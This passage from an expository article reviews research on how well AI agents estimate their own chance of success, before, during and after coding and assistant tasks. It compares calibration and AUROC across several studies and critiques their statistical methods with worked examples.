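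Setting the success rate at 50% shouldn't itself change AUROC, which doesn't depend on the proportion of successes. The choice of tasks might change it, because dropping every task that some models solved and others failed leaves the easiest and the hardest, which are probably easier to tell apart. AUROCs from this experiment are therefore not comparable with those from the first one, but a model's AUROC on its first contract is comparable with that on its ninth, because both positions have the same mix of tasks.

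Measuring overconfidence is more of a problem, because selecting tasks by their outcome can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident, as it did in the accuracy-matched comparisons. On an equal mix of successes and failures, Model L would appear 40 points overconfident and Model S 8 points, even if both stated their true success rates. A calibrated model with an accuracy below 50% would tend to look underconfident.

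Feedback over the nine contracts should correct this overconfidence, but a model received feedback only on the contracts it accepted. Barkan and colleagues stress that the models' predictions stayed above 50% even though the models had experienced failure half the time, but a selective model could fail less often than that. If Model S accepted only tasks it rated at 0.9, it would succeed on 73% of them and could not know that half of all the offers were unsolvable. Selective feedback does less to explain persistent overconfidence in a model that kept accepting nearly every contract.

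In these contracts the models mostly acted on their own estimates, but agents don't always do so. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave a GPT-5.5 agent 64 tasks with an obstacle that made them impossible, such as a request to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent recognized the obstacle in 54 tasks but stopped and gave the right reason in only 26. This tests whether the agent notices that a task is impossible for anyone, rather than whether it knows its own limits.

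### While the work is under way

Barkan and colleagues expected an agent's estimates of its chance of success to improve as it worked and learned more about the task. They ran ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The models could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and gave an estimate after each one.

The results mostly contradicted the hypothesis. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. Only four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning) were significantly better at separating successes from failures when they rated their work after submitting it than when they gave an estimate after the first tool call.

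Claude Sonnet's AUROC rose in the early steps and then fell below its starting point. The models quickly became confident on tasks they would solve, which widened the gap in confidence between successes and failures. On tasks they would fail, their confidence rose more slowly but kept rising, which closed the gap again. For several of the Sonnet models, AUROC recovered much of its loss when they reviewed their submitted work.

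In Hathidara's household-chores experiment, pooled AUROC was misleading because long, failed attempts supplied most of the late steps. Barkan and colleagues avoided this by counting each task once at every step and carrying forward a model's last estimate after it finished. But they ran each model only once on each task, so their results can't separate knowing which tasks are hard from knowing how the current attempt is going.

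The models that solved more tasks typically had no better AUROC, and the reasoning models did about as well as the others or worse on both AUROC and overconfidence. These models were free to reason, so the ban on reasoning in the first experiment can't explain the result. The benefits that Yoon and colleagues found when reasoning models judged their answers to questions may not extend to long coding tasks.

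Kaddour and colleagues also collected estimates during each attempt and found that confidence fell. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, a separate copy of the model read the record so far and estimated the chance of success. The table gives the first and last of these estimates.

| Model | Mean estimate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67%, then 47% | 0.32, then 0.19 | 0.53, then 0.53 |
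| Gemini 3 Pro | 87%, then 67% | 0.65, then 0.54 | 0.49, then 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58%, then 17% | 0.31, then 0.21 | 0.62, then 0.52 |

All three models became better calibrated, but only Gemini 3 Pro became better at telling which attempts would succeed. The models failed most of the tasks, so lowering their confidence on all attempts was enough to reduce the calibration error. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell by 46 points on attempts that succeeded and by 38 on attempts that failed, so the drops were slightly worse than uninformative about which attempts would fail. Its final estimates were underconfident, averaging 17% against a success rate of 27%.

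The two studies differ in several ways that could explain why confidence rose in one and fell in the other. In the first, the agent doing the work rated its own progress. In the second, a fresh copy of the agent reviewed the work and was prompted to look for signs of confusion. The tasks in the second study were also harder.

### After the work is finished

In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the reviewers' confidence was high again once the work was complete. On average, they gave GPT-5.2-Codex's finished code changes a 73% chance of being right and Gemini 3 Pro's a 77% chance. Although these averages were close, the overconfidence gap was 16 points larger for Gemini, and 13 of those points came from its lower success rate.

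Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence almost uniformly. The other two models' confidence fell more on changes that didn't work than on those that did, by 18 points versus 5 for Gemini 3 Pro and 16 versus 8 for Claude Opus 4.5. AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude. These look like real gains in discrimination, but with 100 tasks neither is statistically significant.

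For GPT-5.2-Codex, the researchers could do much better on calibration without any bug hunt. They applied Platt scaling, which passes every estimate through one fitted curve, and the ECE of the ordinary reviews dropped from 0.42 to 0.01. (A constant 35% would have an ECE of zero.)

The study also combined the estimates from before and after the work, with results that depend entirely on the measure.

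| Combined estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex AUROC | GPT-5.2-Codex ECE | Claude Opus 4.5 AUROC | Claude Opus 4.5 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower of the two | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Higher of the two | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

For both models, the three methods rank in opposite orders on ECE and AUROC. Taking the higher estimate makes an overconfident agent more overconfident, but it separates successes from failures best in this small sample. Someone deciding which changes to check first would therefore choose the method with the worst calibration.

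*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines change over time by testing 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 assistant tasks that require web browsing, reading files and writing code. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and changes their bookings in a database. After each task, the agent reviewed its full record and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The study calls the scores "predictability", but they measure confidence in finished work and can't show whether an agent would have known in advance that it would fail.

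Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models, most of all in the Claude family. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated or declined on GAIA, where some recent models did worse than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models have become better at estimating their overall success rate but not at identifying which tasks they fail.

Although discrimination improved on τ-bench and declined on GAIA, it was still better on GAIA. On τ-bench, most agents' confidence did not help in choosing which results to trust, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better than random selection. On GAIA, most agents could raise their accuracy somewhat by withholding their least confident answers. Calibration was also better on GAIA. Every agent was severely overconfident on τ-bench, and only the newer Claude models showed a modest improvement. On GAIA, Claude Opus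 4.7 was consistently underconfident.

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, which probably explains part of this pattern. The rise alone would have improved the calibration of overconfident agents, and it may have left the newer agents with failures that are harder to spot. Rabanser and colleagues instead suggest that τ-bench's limited set of actions makes success easier to predict and that the simulated customer's reactions may give the agent a clue about how it is doing, whereas the open web is unpredictable.

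Chance could also explain the τ-bench result, because the main analysis uses only 26 tasks. If an agent solved 18 of them and its true AUROC were 0.70, a single run would give a 95% interval of about ±0.21. The researchers ran every task five times, which could narrow the interval to about ±0.09, but only if five runs of one task were as informative as runs of five different tasks. At the same accuracy, one run of GAIA's 165 tasks would give an interval of about ±0.08.

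Ties in confidence may also affect the scores. The paper's formula for discrimination counts the pairs in which the success has higher confidence than the failure and gives no credit for ties, although the paper describes the result as equivalent to AUROC. If the researchers' software followed the formula literally, Model S would score 0.50 instead of 0.71, and scores would fall most for agents that favour a few round numbers.

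### Is the predictability score independent of accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues say that their measures of reliability are independent of raw accuracy, which would make it fair to compare agents with different capabilities. They take steps to achieve this for some of the measures. To score how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at the same task, for instance, they divide the variance of its results by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its success rate on the task.

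The main predictability score is one minus the Brier score, with no such correction, so it contains the accuracy term in full. The table shows how this affects the scores of Models S and L and of two agents whose confidence never varies.

| Accuracy | Model S or L | Always states its own accuracy | Always states 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.79 (S) | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.91 (L) | 0.91 | 0.90 |

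If an agent is always certain, its predictability score equals its accuracy. This case is plausible, given how overconfident every agent was on τ-bench.

In the paper's appendix, Rabanser and colleagues address a related objection, that measuring reliability is redundant because a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. They accept that a model with perfect accuracy would be trivially well calibrated, but reply that current models are far from perfect and that two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that users can learn to avoid, while the other fails on different tasks in every run. They also list as a limitation that their method of separating reliability from capability is one of several possible strategies.

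The reply meets the objection it addresses, because predictability does contain information that accuracy lacks. Model S scores higher than a constant forecast with the same accuracy. But predictability also rises with accuracy, even when accuracy is well below perfect. The Brier skill score would have been more consistent with the researchers' own consistency measure, since both divide by *a*(1 − *a*) in much the same way.

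The flaw doesn't overturn the paper's main conclusion that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, so replacing Model S with Model L would raise it by 0.04 if the other two scores stayed the same. For overconfident agents like those on τ-bench, higher accuracy tends to raise the predictability score, so reliability may lag accuracy by more than the paper reports. Below 50% accuracy, higher accuracy can lower the score, because the accuracy term then grows as an agent improves.

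The findings about calibration and discrimination don't depend on the combined score, because the paper also reports an ECE-based score and AUROC separately.

### When the benchmark is wrong

Rabanser and colleagues kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. They found that removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy significantly and improved predictability for almost every agent, with the largest gains in calibration. Consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve.

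The researchers' explanation is that an agent can look overconfident when it solves a task and reports high confidence but the answer key is wrong. Corrections to Humanity's Last Exam lowered Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error in the same way.

The lower error is the fairer figure, since an agent shouldn't lose points for the benchmark's mistakes. But correcting a benchmark doesn't make the agent better at finding its own failures. If a study compared an old model on the full benchmark with a new model on the cleaned one, the improvement due to the audit would look like progress in the new model.

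### Knowing which skills are strong

A user deciding what kinds of work to give a model may care less about single tasks than about whole subjects, for example whether the model is better at medicine than at physics. A model can be good at judging its individual answers (item-level self-assessment) but bad at ranking its own skills (task-level self-assessment).

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in each of two subjects.

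| Subject | Right answers | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 80 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Physics | 60 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.74 |

Every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so AUROC is 1. Yet the model's mean confidence is higher in physics, its weaker subject. Conversely, a model's mean confidence can rank its subjects correctly even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within any of them.

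Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) report a possible real case in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*. Their study is mainly about how models forget old skills when they learn new ones, but an appendix tests three small Qwen models on seven multiple-choice tasks. They used the probability of the chosen option as the measure of confidence, and calculated the rank correlation between a model's mean confidence on each task and its accuracy there. A correlation of 1 would mean that confidence ranked the tasks in the same order as accuracy.

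| Model | AUROC, single answers | ECE | Brier score | Rank correlation across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.681 | 0.331 | 0.332 | 0.679 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.756 | 0.238 | 0.239 | 0.607 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.787 | 0.069 | 0.139 | 0.857 |

Qwen3-4B is better than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on every measure for single answers but worse at ranking the tasks. But the difference in ranking is tiny, and with only seven tasks, swapping two neighbouring tasks in the order of confidence can change the correlation by that much. A correlation across seven tasks must also reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, and neither Qwen3 model's does. The result is a reminder that a model can be better at assessing single answers and still be worse at ranking tasks, but it isn't good evidence that the two abilities diverge as models grow.

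Another reason to doubt the improvement in ECE is that each Qwen3 model's ECE is almost identical to its Brier score. This would happen if a model were certain of every answer, because both scores would then equal its error rate. Qwen3-4B's better calibration may therefore be little more than a lower error rate, though that wouldn't explain its higher AUROC.

Qwen3.5-4B leads on every measure, although it has the same nominal size as Qwen3-4B. Cho and colleagues point out that the two models differ in both architecture and training, so the lead is not evidence about the effect of scale alone.

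In all these results, the researchers inferred the ranking from the models' confidence in the options they chose. The models didn't rank their skills themselves, or estimate how well they would do in a subject before seeing its questions. The number of options may also have affected the ranking, because confidence in the chosen option can't fall below 50% when there are two options but can fall to 25% when there are four. Guessing also gives an average accuracy of 50% with two options and 25% with four, so a model could get part of the ranking right without knowing anything about its skills.

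A user who has a few graded answers can often estimate a model's accuracy without relying on its self-assessment. Cho and colleagues estimated each model's accuracy on a task from a small random sample of graded answers. With four answers per task, the estimates for Qwen3-4B were off by 16 points on average, while its mean confidence differed from its accuracy by 24 points. For Qwen3.5-4B, mean confidence was off by 6 points, slightly better than an estimate from 16 graded answers and worse than one from 64.
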